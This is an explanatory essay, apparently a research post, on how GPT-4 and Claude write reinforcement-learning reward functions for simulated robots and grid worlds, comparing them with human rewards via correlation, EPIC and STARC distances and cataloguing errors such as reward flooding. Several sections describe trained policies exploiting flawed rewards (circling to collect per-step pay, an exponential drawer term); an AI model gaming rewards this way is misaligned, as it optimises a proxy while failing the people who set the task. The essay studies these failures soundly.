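| Pick Cube, GPT-4 without an example | −0.3d | 0.2, or −0.2 if not holding the cube | None |

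GPT-4's reward function for Lift Cube uses the bonuses from the human function for Pick Cube, and its function for Pick Cube uses those from the human function for Lift Cube. The obvious explanation is that GPT-4 was given each task's human code as the example for the other task. Without an example, it used neither tanh nor those bonus values.

GPT-4's reward function for Pick Cube has the same structure as the human one but different weights. It seems much more likely that GPT-4 copied these weights from Lift Cube than that it tuned them. Xie and colleagues, who note the difference, take it as a sign that language models can tune such weights.

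The copied numbers changed what the reward encourages. Under the human function for Pick Cube, a robot that holds the cube at the target while still moving earns at most 3 points per step, 1 each for approaching, grasping and placing. Once it keeps still, it earns 5, so stopping is worth at least 2 points per step. Under GPT-4's function, the same three terms add up to 1 + 0.25 + 1 = 2.25, and success also earns 2.25, so stopping is worth almost nothing. The human function for Lift Cube has the same quirk. It doesn't seem to have mattered, since Xie and colleagues list Pick Cube among the tasks where generated code did better than the human code. Still, a feature of one person's reward function turned up in a model's function for a different task, and the model didn't need to have seen it in training.

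The example also had more influence than the instructions. Both versions of the prompt suggest a staged reward, but without an example GPT-4 mostly just summed the stages. With an example, it separated them with conditions, as the human code does. But a poor example can do harm. On a door-opening task, the function GPT-4 wrote with an example lacked a reward for moving the door, and the robot learned more slowly than with the function written without an example. Xie and colleagues attribute such cases to the quality and relevance of the example.

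They also suggest that experts could write the first examples in the pool and generated code could be added later. A habit in one expert's function could then pass from one generated function to the next through a long series.

Some patterns in the code don't come from the prompt. Xie and colleagues print three functions that GPT-4 wrote without being given an example, for lifting a cube, picking up a cube and turning a tap. In all three, the main weights add up to exactly 1 (0.4 + 0.4 + 0.2, 0.3 + 0.5 + 0.2 and 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.7), and the weight on the action penalty is 0.01. The prompt mentions neither number. Both patterns plausibly come from training text, although three functions are a small sample and anyone dividing up importance might choose weights that add up to 1.

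### General advice on writing rewards

Eureka gives GPT-4 a task description, the lines of simulator code that compute the robot's observations, which a script extracts, and general advice on writing reward functions. It uses no task-specific prompts, reward templates or examples, as Ma and colleagues say, but the general advice contains human conventions.

Ma and colleagues recommend exponentials to bring the reward into a fixed range. Each transformed term must then have its own temperature, written as a named variable. Their sample function header has two inputs, the position of an object and the position of a goal. The obvious use of these is to measure the distance between them.

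GPT-4 receives more advice with the training summary after each round. It must rewrite the whole reward function if the success rate stays near zero, and rescale any term that is much larger than the rest. If a term hardly changes, GPT-4 should consider adjusting the term's scale or temperature, rewriting the term or dropping it. An experienced engineer tuning a reward by trial and error would probably follow similar rules.

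Ma and colleagues do five runs per task, and each run produces up to 80 functions, for a total of up to 400. They delete the older rounds from the conversation, so GPT-4 receives only its initial instructions, the best function from the last round and the feedback on it. The tip about exponentials appears in every round.

GPT-4 took this advice very literally in one of the printed functions. The task was to turn an object in a robot hand, and GPT-4 wrote the main term as exp(−20 × gap), where the gap measures the rotation still needed. On the next line it set a variable called rotation_temp to 20, but the code never uses that variable. GPT-4 kept the unused line in the next version. It most likely included the line because the prompt required a named temperature.

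GPT-4 could also follow the tip without achieving its purpose. The term exp(−d/T) stays between 0 and 1 because the distance d is never negative. For a running humanoid, GPT-4 wrote exp(v/T), where v is forward speed and the temperature T is 1. This term has no upper limit, and during training it rose from about 1 to more than 200, while a similar term for torso height stayed at about 3.3. GPT-4 then raised the temperatures to rebalance the two terms but kept the exponentials. An engineer might make the same mistake, but here the prompt is the most direct source of the exponential.

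In a separate experiment, Ma and colleagues started Eureka from a human-written reward. One task was to pour from a kettle into a bucket with two robot hands. The human-written function penalised the distance from each hand's fingers to the handle it should hold, and rewarded bringing the spout to the bucket only when both distances were below 0.7. In its first revision, GPT-4 put the finger distances inside exponentials and changed the weights, but it measured the same quantities and kept the 0.7 threshold.

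### Traces of the deleted reward

Removing the reward function from the source code doesn't remove everything that people wrote for it. The observation code for the humanoid task still contains two variables called potentials and prev_potentials. The first is

Φₜ = −dₜ/Δt

where dₜ is the distance to a target and Δt is the length of a time step. The second is the value from the step before. Subtracting one from the other gives

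Φₜ − Φₜ₋₁ = (dₜ₋₁ − dₜ)/Δt

which is a progress bonus, scaled to measure the humanoid's speed towards the target. The policy doesn't need these variables, since neither is in the list of observations it receives. They are probably there because the deleted reward function used them. Even their name comes from the theory of shaping.

The variables left over from the human-designed reward made that design easier to repeat, because GPT-4 could have built its own reward from them with a single subtraction. But there's no sign that GPT-4 used them. In the humanoid functions that Ma and colleagues print, it rewarded forward speed directly.

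A much larger hint appears in the experiment described earlier, in which a person commented on the humanoid's gait. In GPT-4's answers, the function header lists inputs called energy_cost_scale, joints_at_limit_cost_scale and death_cost. The code uses all three from the first version on. It deducts points for effort and for joints close to their limits, and it replaces the whole reward with the death cost if the humanoid is no longer upright.

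The task was to run as fast as possible. Getting from that goal to a variable called joints_at_limit_cost_scale takes some knowledge of how people write these rewards, and the list of variables in the header very likely comes from the human reward function for the same task. It isn't clear how the list reached GPT-4, because the header appears only in the model's answers. If Ma and colleagues supplied the header, GPT-4 was writing code for variables that people had already named. If GPT-4 recalled it, the model must have seen that code, or something very like it, in training. Ma and colleagues don't list a supplied header among their changes to the usual procedure, which is some evidence that GPT-4 recalled it. But the answers also ignore the output format that the usual prompt requires, which suggests that the prompt was different in this experiment.

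Another humanoid run gives clearer evidence of a habit GPT-4 learned in its own training. In response to a posture term that hardly changed while the robot trained, GPT-4 added a penalty on what it called "action energy" to the next version of the reward. Neither the task description, the general advice nor the printed observation code mentions energy. The code does include the robot's actions, but the idea of penalising them seems to have come from the model. The human-written reward for Gym's humanoid also has an effort penalty. However, this is only one run, and an engineer might arrive at the same idea by thinking about real motors.

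### What GPT-4 could have read before September 2021

Ma and colleagues argue that GPT-4 probably knew little about their tasks. Nine of the 29 tasks come from Isaac Gym, a robot simulator, and the other 20 from a collection of tasks for two robot hands. Both were released around or after September 2021, GPT-4's knowledge cutoff.

In an appendix, they add that many of the Isaac Gym tasks were already common in research, even if GPT-4 had not seen Isaac Gym's own versions. They thought the generated functions might therefore differ from the human ones only cosmetically, so they measured the correlation between the two and found that it was mostly weak.

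GPT-4's training cutoff makes it unlikely that the model copied Isaac Gym's reward functions from memory, but its training data may still have included earlier versions of the same tasks. Gym has been public since 2016, and OpenAI's block-turning hand, from 2018, had almost the same task as one of the hands in Isaac Gym. Ma and colleagues also ran Eureka on the humanoid from Gym, to which the cutoff argument doesn't apply.

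Knowing when the benchmarks appeared helps to rule out copying of whole reward functions, but it helps very little in judging whether GPT-4 had learned the usual ways of writing them. A programmer who has never seen a particular robot can still penalise its effort, having seen people do so for other robots. The 20 two-handed tasks are the best protected from memorised answers, because the paper describing them came out in 2022, but they still involve reaching, grasping and turning things.

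The argument is probably weaker still for newer models, although this is an inference that none of these papers tests. A model trained on web text from 2024 or later may well have seen Isaac Gym's source code, including the human-written rewards. Deleting the reward from the prompt would then no longer ensure that the model had not seen it.

Such a model may also have been trained on reward functions written by other models. Xie and colleagues print human and generated functions one after another, and Ma and colleagues said they would release all their prompts, environments and generated rewards. Researchers are still building on this work. *Reward Evolution with Graph-of-Thoughts* (2025) and *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) both cite Yu and colleagues. GPT-4 put named temperatures in its exponentials because of an instruction in its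 prompt. A later model trained on enough of the resulting functions might do the same without the instruction.

Researchers also reuse each other's prompts. Xie and colleagues adapted Yu and colleagues' prompt for a comparison, and Field and colleagues used a version of Eureka's loop for the touch-sensing hand they built. Two laboratories with different language models could end up with the same conventions in their reward code because they started from the same prompt.

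### Learned reward models and their base models

None of the three systems' designers ran an experiment to separate the influence of training text from that of the prompt. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied a related question about a different kind of reward. They examined how much a reward model's scores still reflect the language model it was built from. A reward model is a neural network that scores text, and developers use it to train chatbots. They usually start from a language model that has finished pretraining, its first stage of training, and train it further on people's choices between pairs of answers.

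Researchers examined 10 leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma. They posed a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. In earlier work, one Gemma-based model gave the highest scores to variations of "Love" and a Llama-based model to variations of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same human choices.

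The 2026 study used 54 versions of the question and a list of words that psychologists had sorted into agency (success, skills) and communion (friends, relationships). In versions about the greatest thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based models did. In versions about the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The effects were medium-sized, with a Cohen's d (the difference between two averages in standard deviations) of 0.40 to 0.43.

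To find the source, Christian and colleagues compared the language models underneath. For any two language models, with probabilities π₁ and π₂ of giving answer y to question x, they define

r(x, y) = log π₂(y|x) − log π₁(y|x)

Apart from a scaling factor and a constant for each question, this is the reward that would turn the first model into the second. If Llama gives "Freedom" with probability 0.2 and Gemma with probability 0.05, the reward for "Freedom" in going from Gemma to Llama is log 4, or about 1.39. The formula can also give huge values to junk that neither model would write, so Christian and colleagues multiply it by the average of the two probabilities.

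They compared 21 pairs of Llama and Gemma models in this way, and in every pair the Llama model scored "Freedom" higher relative to "Love" than the Gemma model did. They also found the difference between agency and communion in versions of the models that had only been pretrained. When they trained their own reward models on both families with identical data and settings, the difference appeared again, and they call it "surprisingly durable".

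This makes it more plausible that pretraining could leave habits in reward code too, but the comparison is loose. A reward model starts with the language model's parameters, so you would expect something to carry over, whereas reward code is text that the language model writes. A preference for the word "Freedom" is also very different from a habit of penalising effort. Christian and colleagues also found differences between model families, which is a reason to doubt that all language models have the same habits when they write rewards.

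Their method would transfer well to reward code. A researcher could give two language models exactly the same Eureka prompt and compare the conventions in the code they write. Any differences beyond chance variation between samples would come from the models, since the prompt was the same. Ma and colleagues ran a similar comparison when they replaced GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, but they measured how well the reward functions worked, not which conventions they contained. If both models used a convention, the prompt or the task might still have suggested it. To check whether the prompt did, the researcher could delete its advice one piece at a time. If the models stopped using exponentials when the tip about exponentials was deleted, the tip was the source.

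## How closely generated rewards resemble human ones

You can compare a generated reward function with a human one by reading the code of both, or by running both on the same robot movements and comparing the rewards they give. Generated code looks like human-written code, but the rewards it gives mostly don't match those from human functions.

### Fifteen reward functions side by side

The table below counts conventions in 15 published reward functions for simulated robots. People wrote five, and GPT-4 wrote the other ten: six for Ma and colleagues, three for Xie and colleagues, and one for Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), whose paper *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* describes a cheaper alternative to Eureka.

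This section covers selected examples and is not a survey. It leaves out generated functions that started from human code or probably reused variable names from it. Where a paper prints several versions of a function, the table uses the last one.

| Convention | Human (5) | Ma and colleagues (6) | Xie and colleagues (3) | Sun and colleagues (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance or angle to a target | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
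| Exponential or tanh | 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Clip on a term | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Action penalty | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Bonus or penalty for a grasp or a set distance | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Extra reward on success | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Constant added at every step | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Progress bonus or potential-based shaping | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Human designers also use every convention that GPT-4 used in these examples. None of these five human functions has an action penalty, but the human-written reward for Gym's humanoid does.

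But how often each convention appears seems to depend heavily on the prompt. Ma and colleagues' prompt recommended exponentials, and all six of their functions contain them, but only one includes an action penalty. Xie and colleagues' prompt listed an action penalty, and all three of their functions include one, but none contains an exponential. Both groups used the same version of GPT-4. Their tasks differed, but the prompts look like the better explanation. Sun and colleagues adapted Xie and colleagues' descriptions of the robots and tasks, and their function looks much more like Xie and colleagues' than like Ma and colleagues'.

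Half of the generated functions use an action penalty, but none of the human ones do. A possible reason appears in the human function for pushing two blocks, which computes an action penalty but never adds it to the total. A comment in the code describes the total as a sum of position, orientation, action penalty, success bonus and fall penalty, but the line that calculates the reward uses only distances. Ma and colleagues interpret these leftovers as signs of trial and error. A language model trained on such files would learn from the comments and abandoned lines as well as from the code that people ended up using.

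None of the 15 functions rewards a change in distance or uses potential-based shaping. When human designers and GPT-4 reward being close to something, both do so at every step, which brings back the risk that the agent will hover near the goal.

### Familiar terms that do something else

GPT-4 sometimes included conventional elements that had no effect. In one function for turning a block, it clipped exp(−10d) to between 0 and 1, but d is a distance, so the value is always in that range. The first version of Sun and colleagues' function, for turning a lock, set a weight of −0.5 for an orientation term but never computed the term because, according to a comment, the lock has no target orientation. GPT-4 seems to have started from a list of the usual terms and only then checked which ones applied.

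The human and generated functions for pushing two blocks show how much can differ under a similar form. Two robot hands must push each block to its own goal. Without its constants, the human function is

r = −(f₁ + f₂) − 5(g₁ + g₂)

where f₁ and f₂ are each hand's five fingertip distances added together, and g₁ and g₂ are the distances from the blocks to their goals. GPT-4's function is

r = 0.25 × [exp(−0.5g₁) + exp(−0.5g₂) + exp(−0.1h₁) + exp(−0.1h₂)]

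where h₁ and h₂ are the distances from the hands to the object.

Both functions reward hands for being near blocks and blocks for being near goals. In the human function, bringing one hand's fingertips 10 centimetres closer adds 0.5 to the reward, as does pushing a block 10 centimetres closer to its goal. GPT-4's function gives about five times as much reward for the last 10 centimetres of pushing as for the last 10 centimetres of reaching. More seriously, the task has two blocks, but GPT-4's function takes the position of only one object and measures its distance to both goals. Ma and colleagues present this function as clean and easy to interpret, and it is, but a reader who checked only which terms it contains would not notice that the second block is missing.

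The same conventions still appear in 2026. *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning* gives an example reward for a robot dog that should walk at a target speed v*. The reward is a weighted sum of terms for speed, stability and smoothness, and the speed term is 1 − |v − v*|/v*.

The framework in that paper also measures resemblance between pieces of reward code. For each term Rᵢ, a language model writes several versions, and the framework calculates an uncertainty score

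U(Rᵢ) = 1 − max(S_text, S_semantic)

S_text compares the versions as strings of characters. S_semantic compares them using a neural network trained on code, which is meant to recognise when differently worded code has a similar purpose. If the scores are 0.7 and 0.95, the uncertainty is 0.05, and the term is a low priority for revision. But a language model that makes the same mistake in every version will also produce similar code, so the framework would assign low uncertainty to the mistake.

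Comparing code as text can also mislead. The expressions exp(−20d) and exp(20d) differ by one character, but the first falls with distance and the second rises. Two programs can also look very different and compute the same thing, which is the reason Ma and colleagues gave for comparing the numbers the programs output.

### Eureka's correlation test

For the correlation test mentioned earlier, Ma and colleagues trained a policy on a Eureka reward and collected every transition from training, meaning each state, the action taken and the state that followed. For each transition, they computed the Eureka reward Rₑ and the human reward Rₕ. They then calculated the Pearson correlation

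ρ = cov(Rₑ, Rₕ)/(σₑσₕ)

where cov is the covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together, and σₑ and σₕ are the standard deviations. The correlation is 1 if plotting one reward against the other gives a rising straight line, −1 if it gives a falling one, and 0 if there is no linear relationship.

They did this on all nine Isaac Gym tasks and compared each correlation with the reward's human-normalised score:

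(M − S)/|H − S|

M, H and S are the results on the task metric after training on the Eureka reward, the human reward and the task metric itself, respectively. If H is higher than S, a score of 1 means that Eureka's reward did as well as the human one.

Most Eureka rewards correlated only weakly with the human rewards and outperformed them. The average correlation tended to be lower on harder tasks. A few Eureka rewards correlated negatively with the human ones and still performed much better.

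Ma and colleagues suggest that human rewards are further from optimal on hard tasks, which leaves more room for Eureka's rewards to differ from them and perform better. In their view, the negative correlations demonstrate that Eureka can "discover novel reward design principles that may run counter to human intuition".

The correlation test is good evidence that GPT-4 did not simply copy human reward functions. If it had only renamed the variables in a human function, or multiplied the whole function by 10, the correlation would have been exactly 1.

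The lower correlations on harder tasks have at least two possible explanations. Ma and colleagues note that those tasks are also less common in the research literature, so GPT-4 may have come closer to the human rewards on tasks where it had read more of them, as you would expect if it had learned from human designers. Or simple tasks may leave less room for rewards to differ. Balancing a pole on a cart involves four observed numbers and one action, while the robot hand has 211 observed numbers and 20 actions. Nine tasks are too few to separate these explanations, and Ma and colleagues didn't run the test on their 20 two-handed tasks, for which GPT-4 was least likely to have seen the human rewards.

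### A mistake about rotation

Ma and colleagues print two of the negatively correlated rewards but don't analyse their formulas. The calculations in this part and the next are not theirs.

The first reward is for turning a block in a robot hand to a target orientation. Its correlation with the human reward is −0.26. It did clearly better than the human reward, with a human-normalised score of 1.45.

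The simulator stores an orientation as a quaternion, a set of four numbers. Reversing the sign of all four gives the same orientation. Two orientations can be compared using the dot product d, which is the sum of the products of their matching numbers. The orientations are identical if d is 1 or −1, and half a turn apart if d is 0.

GPT-4 treated d as if it were a distance. It calculated min(d, 1 − d), commenting that this keeps the value between 0 and 1, and set the rotation reward to exp(−0.5 × min(d, 1 − d)).

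| d | Rotation still needed | min(d, 1 − d) | Rotation reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 120° | 0.5 | 0.78 |
| 0 | 180° | 0 | 1.00 |
| −1 | 0° | −1 | 1.65 |

A block half a turn away from its target can earn as much reward as a block in exactly the right orientation. A block in the right orientation earns either 1 or 1.65, depending on the sign of d, which has no physical meaning. The human-written functions that Ma and colleagues print for other tasks avoid this by calculating the actual angle, which is zero whether d is 1 or −1.

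The shape of this reward may explain how it beat the human one, though nobody appears to have tested this. The reward is lowest at d = 0.5 and rises from there towards d = 1 and d = −1, which both represent the correct orientation. As long as the simulator's quaternions change smoothly while the block turns, a policy that keeps increasing the reward will reach the target, though it may go the long way round.

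As d goes from 0 to 0.5, the block gets closer to its target but the generated reward falls, whereas any sensible human reward would rise. This could also explain some of the negative correlation.

The fingertip term has a similar problem. It's meant to reward fingertips for being close to the block, but GPT-4 multiplied each fingertip's distance by 0 whenever that distance was 0.1 or more. A distant fingertip therefore counts as having a distance of 0 and earns the maximum. A separate penalty of 0.5 applies unless every fingertip is within 0.1. With a rotation reward of 1, a hand with all its fingertips just inside the limit earns about 0.37 per step, while a hand with all of them outside it earns 0.5.

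This reward function differs from what a competent human designer would write, but the difference seems to come from two mistakes, so it is weak support for a new design principle. One of the mistakes happened to leave the peak of the rotation reward at the target orientation.

### A drawer worth 2,400 points

The second reward is for a robot arm opening a cabinet drawer, and it has a correlation of −0.30 and a score of 11.98. It is the sum of three terms:

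r = 1/(1 + 20g) + exp(−20(l + r′)) + exp(20x)

where g is the distance from the gripper to the handle, l and r′ are the distances from its two fingers to the handle, and x is how far the drawer is open.

The first two terms can't exceed 1, but the third can because its exponent is positive. It is 1 when the drawer is shut, about 7 when x is 0.1, about 55 at 0.2, and about 2,400 at 0.39, where the task counts as done. As with the running humanoid's speed term, the exponential doesn't keep the reward within a fixed range.

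The opening term ends up more than 1,200 times as large as the maximum of the other two combined. Once the drawer starts to move, the robot gains almost no extra reward for holding the handle well. This might explain the negative correlation. The human reward very likely includes both hand position and drawer opening, because the terms that Ma and colleagues modelled on it for a comparison on this task cover both. If the robot learned to pull the drawer open while holding the handle badly or letting go of it, the human reward could fall as the generated one rose.

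The task metric behind the score of 11.98 is a success rate, so the top of the fraction, M − S, is at most 1, and |H − S| is at most 1/11.98, or about 0.08. Training on the human reward therefore gave a success rate within about 8 percentage points of training on the bare task metric. The human reward was weak on this task, at least with these training settings, so even a modest absolute improvement would have produced a very high score. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that some scores are outliers, and they capped each task's score at 3 when calculating their average.

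GPT-4 measured much the same things a human designer would, namely whether the gripper is at the handle and whether the drawer is open, but it rewarded the open drawer unusually heavily. Elsewhere in the paper, Ma and colleagues suggest that people are good at knowing which quantities matter for a task but less good at turning them into a reward, because Eureka improved even poor human-written functions when it started from them. The drawer reward fits that idea better than the idea that it follows a principle counter to human intuition.

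GPT-4 and human designers may tend to choose the same quantities for a reward function but combine them differently. If so, they would also tend to leave out the same quantities, and comparing reward values would not reveal this.

### Rewards that disagree on every step and agree on every policy

A negative correlation does not even show that two rewards encourage different behaviour. Suppose a robot moves towards a target and its distance at successive steps is 10, 6, 3, 1 and 0. One designer rewards progress, dₜ − dₜ₊₁, and another rewards closeness, −dₜ₊₁:

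| Step | Progress reward | Closeness reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 6 | 4 | −6 |
| 6 to 3 | 3 | −3 |
| 3 to 1 | 2 | −1 |
| 1 to 0 | 1 | 0 |

The progress reward falls as the robot slows down, and the closeness reward rises as it arrives. Their correlation is −0.98.

But look at the returns. Adding up the discounted progress rewards over an endless episode and collecting the terms for each distance gives

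G_progress = d₀ + (1 − γ) × G_closeness

The starting distance d₀ is the same whatever the robot does, and 1 − γ is positive. Ranking policies by return therefore gives the same order under both designers' rewards, although the rewards have a correlation close to −1.

A nonlinear change of scale can also lower the correlation. If x takes the values 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.39, then x and exp(20x) rank the five drawer positions identically, but their correlation is only 0.78 because the largest value of exp(20x) dominates the calculation. Weak correlations between Eureka's rewards and human ones could therefore come partly from differences that don't affect the best policy.

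### Agreeing on values and sharing errors

Even if the correlation did measure agreement about behaviour, it wouldn't measure whether two designers make the same errors.

Suppose the policy visits three transitions during training. The human reward gives them 1, 2 and 3, and the generated reward gives them 2, 3 and 1. The correlation is −0.5, so the generated reward looks very independent of the human one. But both functions could give 10 to a fourth transition that deserves 0, an exploit the policy hasn't found yet. This serious shared error doesn't affect the correlation until the policy finds the exploit and the calculation includes it, which raises the correlation to 0.94.

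Two reward functions might have a correlation of 1 on everything the policy has done so far, even though only one of them gives too much reward for an exploit the policy hasn't tried yet.

Eureka's test compared its generated rewards with human ones on transitions from policies that were training on Eureka's reward. A policy trained on the human reward would probably visit different situations, and the correlation between the two reward functions could then be different.

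There is a deeper problem, which more transitions wouldn't solve. Write the human reward as R* + eₕ and the generated reward as R* + eₘ, where R* is the intended reward and the e terms are the differences from it. The covariance of the two written rewards is then

var(R*) + cov(R*, eₕ) + cov(R*, eₘ) + cov(eₕ, eₘ)

Only the last term measures whether the differences coincide. The first is positive whenever the intended reward varies, because two competent designers will both follow it. If the differences are independent of each other and of R*, and all three have the same variance, the two written rewards have a correlation of 0.5 without any shared error. If the intended reward is constant over the transitions, a correlation of 0.5 comes entirely from the differences.

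Omissions are the clearest case. Xie and colleagues point out that a person who asks a robot to open a cabinet may not say whether to pull the handle or the edge of the door, although pulling the edge is more likely to damage the furniture. If a human designer and a language model both leave out a term for damage, their reward functions share the same error, and comparing the functions' values won't reveal it. The drawer reward above has no term for damage, and neither does the metric Ma and colleagues used to judge it.

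### Distances that ignore harmless shaping

Researchers have developed better ways to compare reward functions. Gleave and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It first converts each reward into a standard form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here S and S′ are states and A is an action, all drawn at random from fixed distributions, and E is the average over those draws. If you put a potential-based shaping reward γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) into this formula, the terms cancel to 0. The standard form therefore removes any such shaping from a reward and keeps the rest.

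EPIC then calculates the Pearson correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen set of transitions and turns it into a distance:

D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 when ρ is 1, about 0.71 when ρ is 0, and 1 when ρ is −1. The progress and closeness rewards in the example above differ only by potential-based shaping and a positive multiplier. The last formula would give a distance of 0.99 if applied to their raw values. Their EPIC distance is 0, consistent with their identical ranking of all policies.

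EPIC draws its random states independently, so it evaluates rewards on transitions that the environment may not allow, such as a block moving from a robot's palm to the far side of the room in one step. Reward code can return strange values for these transitions, which can increase the EPIC distance between two reward functions even if the difference never arises in practice.

Skalse and colleagues (2023) proposed a family of distances called STARC, or Standardised Reward Comparison, that take account of how the environment actually behaves. A STARC distance also puts each reward into a standard form and then rescales it to a common size before measuring the gap. In one version, the standard form of a reward is

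E[R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′)] − V(s)

where V is the expected return of some fixed policy and S′ is the state that follows from s and a in the real environment. This is how much better or worse an action is than what the fixed policy would usually do. A STARC distance is 0 exactly when two rewards rank all policies the same way. Skalse and colleagues also proved that it gives upper and lower bounds on how much return a policy can lose, in the worst case, when it is optimised for one reward and judged by the other.

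EPIC or STARC would test novelty better than the correlation Ma and colleagues used. Running EPIC on the nine Isaac Gym tasks would show how much the generated and human rewards still disagree after harmless shaping is removed. STARC would be harder to run because it needs the environment's transition probabilities or good estimates of them.

Neither distance would show whether the human and the model made the same errors. If a human reward and a generated reward are 0 apart, both may be right, or both may be wrong in the same way. You also need each reward's distance from the intended reward. If both are 0.3 away from it, the distance between them can be anything from 0 to 0.6, and a value near 0 would mean that they share nearly all of their error. These three distances would be enough to answer the question, but two of them require someone to write down the intended reward. That is possible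 in a toy problem such as Booth and colleagues' grid world, where the correct reward is known, but usually impossible for a robot.

The distances also do not measure how easily a policy can learn from a reward. The distance between a sparse reward and the same reward with good potential-based shaping is 0, although training might fail completely on the first and work well on the second.

Sun and colleagues use a cruder test that doesn't need the intended reward. They collect attempts at a task, label each one a success or a failure, and check whether the generated reward scores the successes higher. The strict version requires every success to score higher than every failure, but in practice they accept a function whose accuracy is above a threshold, which appears to be 80%.

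Sun and colleagues compare the average reward per step, because a successful attempt often ends early while a failed one continues to collect reward. But the policy maximises the total. If a success receives 1 point per step for 10 steps and a failure receives 0.5 points per step for 200, the reward function passes their test even though the failure's total is 100 points and the success's is only 10 (ignoring discounting). Comparing totals would catch this error. Sun and colleagues also tested only generated rewards. To compare these with human ones, researchers could score the same labelled attempts with both and count how often both rank the same failure above the same success.

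## What goes wrong in generated rewards, and whether humans make the same errors

A more direct way to look for shared errors is to identify the errors in generated rewards and check whether human designers have made them too. The most systematic attempt at the first step appears to be *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, in which Youting Wang and colleagues (2026) sorted 49 generated reward functions by type of error.

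### Forty-nine functions sent back for revision

Wang and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, write reward functions for four simulated robots and nine puzzles from MiniGrid, a collection of grid worlds. In the puzzle DoorKey-8×8, the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal while seeing only the nearby part of the grid. They trained the policies with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used algorithm.

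Each new reward function first went through a short training run, of 500 attempts for the puzzles. If the policy succeeded less than 95% of the time, Claude received the results with a diagnosis and rewrote the function, up to three times. The 49 functions come from the logs of these revisions. Wang and colleagues gave each one a single label for its main fault:

| Main fault | What it means | Functions |
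|---|---|---|
| Reward flooding | Small payments on every step outweigh the reward for finishing | 23 |
| Misread semantics or interface | The code misunderstands what an action or a piece of data means | 17 |
| Other | Bonuses too small to help, mixed faults, or no clear fault | 9 |

We can't infer from these counts how often Claude makes each error, because the sample excluded functions that worked the first time. On the hardest puzzles no version came near 95%, so even a sound function would have been sent back for revision. One run could also supply several functions, each a rewrite of the last.

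The people who devised the categories also assigned the labels. As a check, they had a second Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, label the functions independently. It agreed with the human labels on 35 of the 49 functions, finding all 17 misreadings but only 15 of the 23 cases of flooding. It put the other eight in the rare or mixed categories, so the boundary of the flooding label is unclear.

### Paying for every step

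One function for DoorKey-8×8 gave the agent 0.02 for each step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles, collected plenty of reward and solved the puzzle about 5% of the time. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Wang and colleagues used, an endless stream of such payments is worth up to 2, while the goal is worth about 1. (An agent walking in circles gets somewhat less than 2, because turning earns nothing.)

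The bonus for holding the key is a less clear-cut case. It gave the agent 0.01 for each step it held the key while the door was still shut, worth up to 1 in total. Opening the door ended this bonus but added a reward of 0.25 and gave access to the goal. If the goal is ten steps beyond the door, an agent that is certain to reach it gets 0.25 + 0.99¹⁰, or about 1.15, by opening the door. That is more than it would get by holding the key forever, so the bonus doesn't change the best policy. But a half-trained agent that reaches the goal on fewer than about 83% of its attempts does better by keeping the door shut. In the short training run, the policy trained on this function succeeded 29% of the time.

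Wang and colleagues point out that one-time bonuses are close to potential-based shaping. Give each milestone i a flag mᵢ, which changes from 0 to 1 when the agent reaches it, and a bonus bᵢ. Then use the potential

Φ = b₁m₁ + b₂m₂ + …

If the bonus for picking up the key is 0.2 and γ is 0.99, the shaping reward γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) is 0.198 at pickup and −0.002 on every later step while the agent holds the key. Exact shaping therefore slightly penalizes the agent for lingering with the key, whereas Claude's function rewarded it for lingering.

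Human designers have made this kind of error. Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle also went in circles, and one participant in the study by Booth and colleagues wrote a reward for which the best policy was to drink forever. The error is easy to make because a reward of 0.02 looks harmless next to the reward of 1 for reaching the goal.

The MiniGrid prompt told Claude to give bonuses only once and to avoid continuous rewards, but Claude rewarded the agent for having the key at every step. Flooding is therefore better evidence of a habit the model already had than Eureka's exponentials are, because Eureka's prompt recommended exponentials. The MiniGrid prompt probably contributed too, since it suggested reward sizes from 0.01 upwards and the key bonus was exactly 0.01. The error also need not come from training text, since anyone who thinks having the key is good might decide to reward having it.

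Flooding was the more common fault on the robot tasks, and misreading was in MiniGrid. The robot tasks used a different prompt, which encouraged rewards based on distance. The standard human-written reward functions for walking robots also give reward for speed and survival at every step, so a per-step reward is normal on those tasks and the fault is its size.

The automatic diagnosis also gave false warnings of reward hacking on the walking tasks. These tasks have no definition of success, so the success rate was always zero, and any high reward triggered the warning. Claude responded by removing useful terms. Some of the functions in the revision logs may therefore have had no serious flaws until Claude revised them in response to a false warning.

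### Misreading the environment

In MiniGrid, action 0 turns the agent left, action 1 turns it right and action 2 moves it forward. Some of Claude's functions mixed up these numbers, and Wang and colleagues added a warning to the revision prompt that the numbers are not directions. A function that treats action 1 as moving right would reward the agent for turning on the spot.

The original prompt listed the action numbers, so Claude had the information it needed. But the printed version describes action 0 as "left", not "turn left", and a hurried programmer could misread that too. In many other grid worlds, including the one Booth and colleagues used, the agent moves in compass directions. If Claude carried that convention over from code it had read, the error came from human practice, even though a designer who knew MiniGrid would be unlikely to make it.

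A MiniGrid reward function receives a dictionary called info, with entries such as the agent's position and what it is carrying. Some of Claude's functions also looked up entries that don't exist. If there is no entry called door_open, the expression info["door_open"] stops the program with an error, which a test run can catch before training. The expression info.get("door_open", False) returns False every time, so the code runs but the agent never gets the bonus for opening the door. Claude's printed functions use .get.

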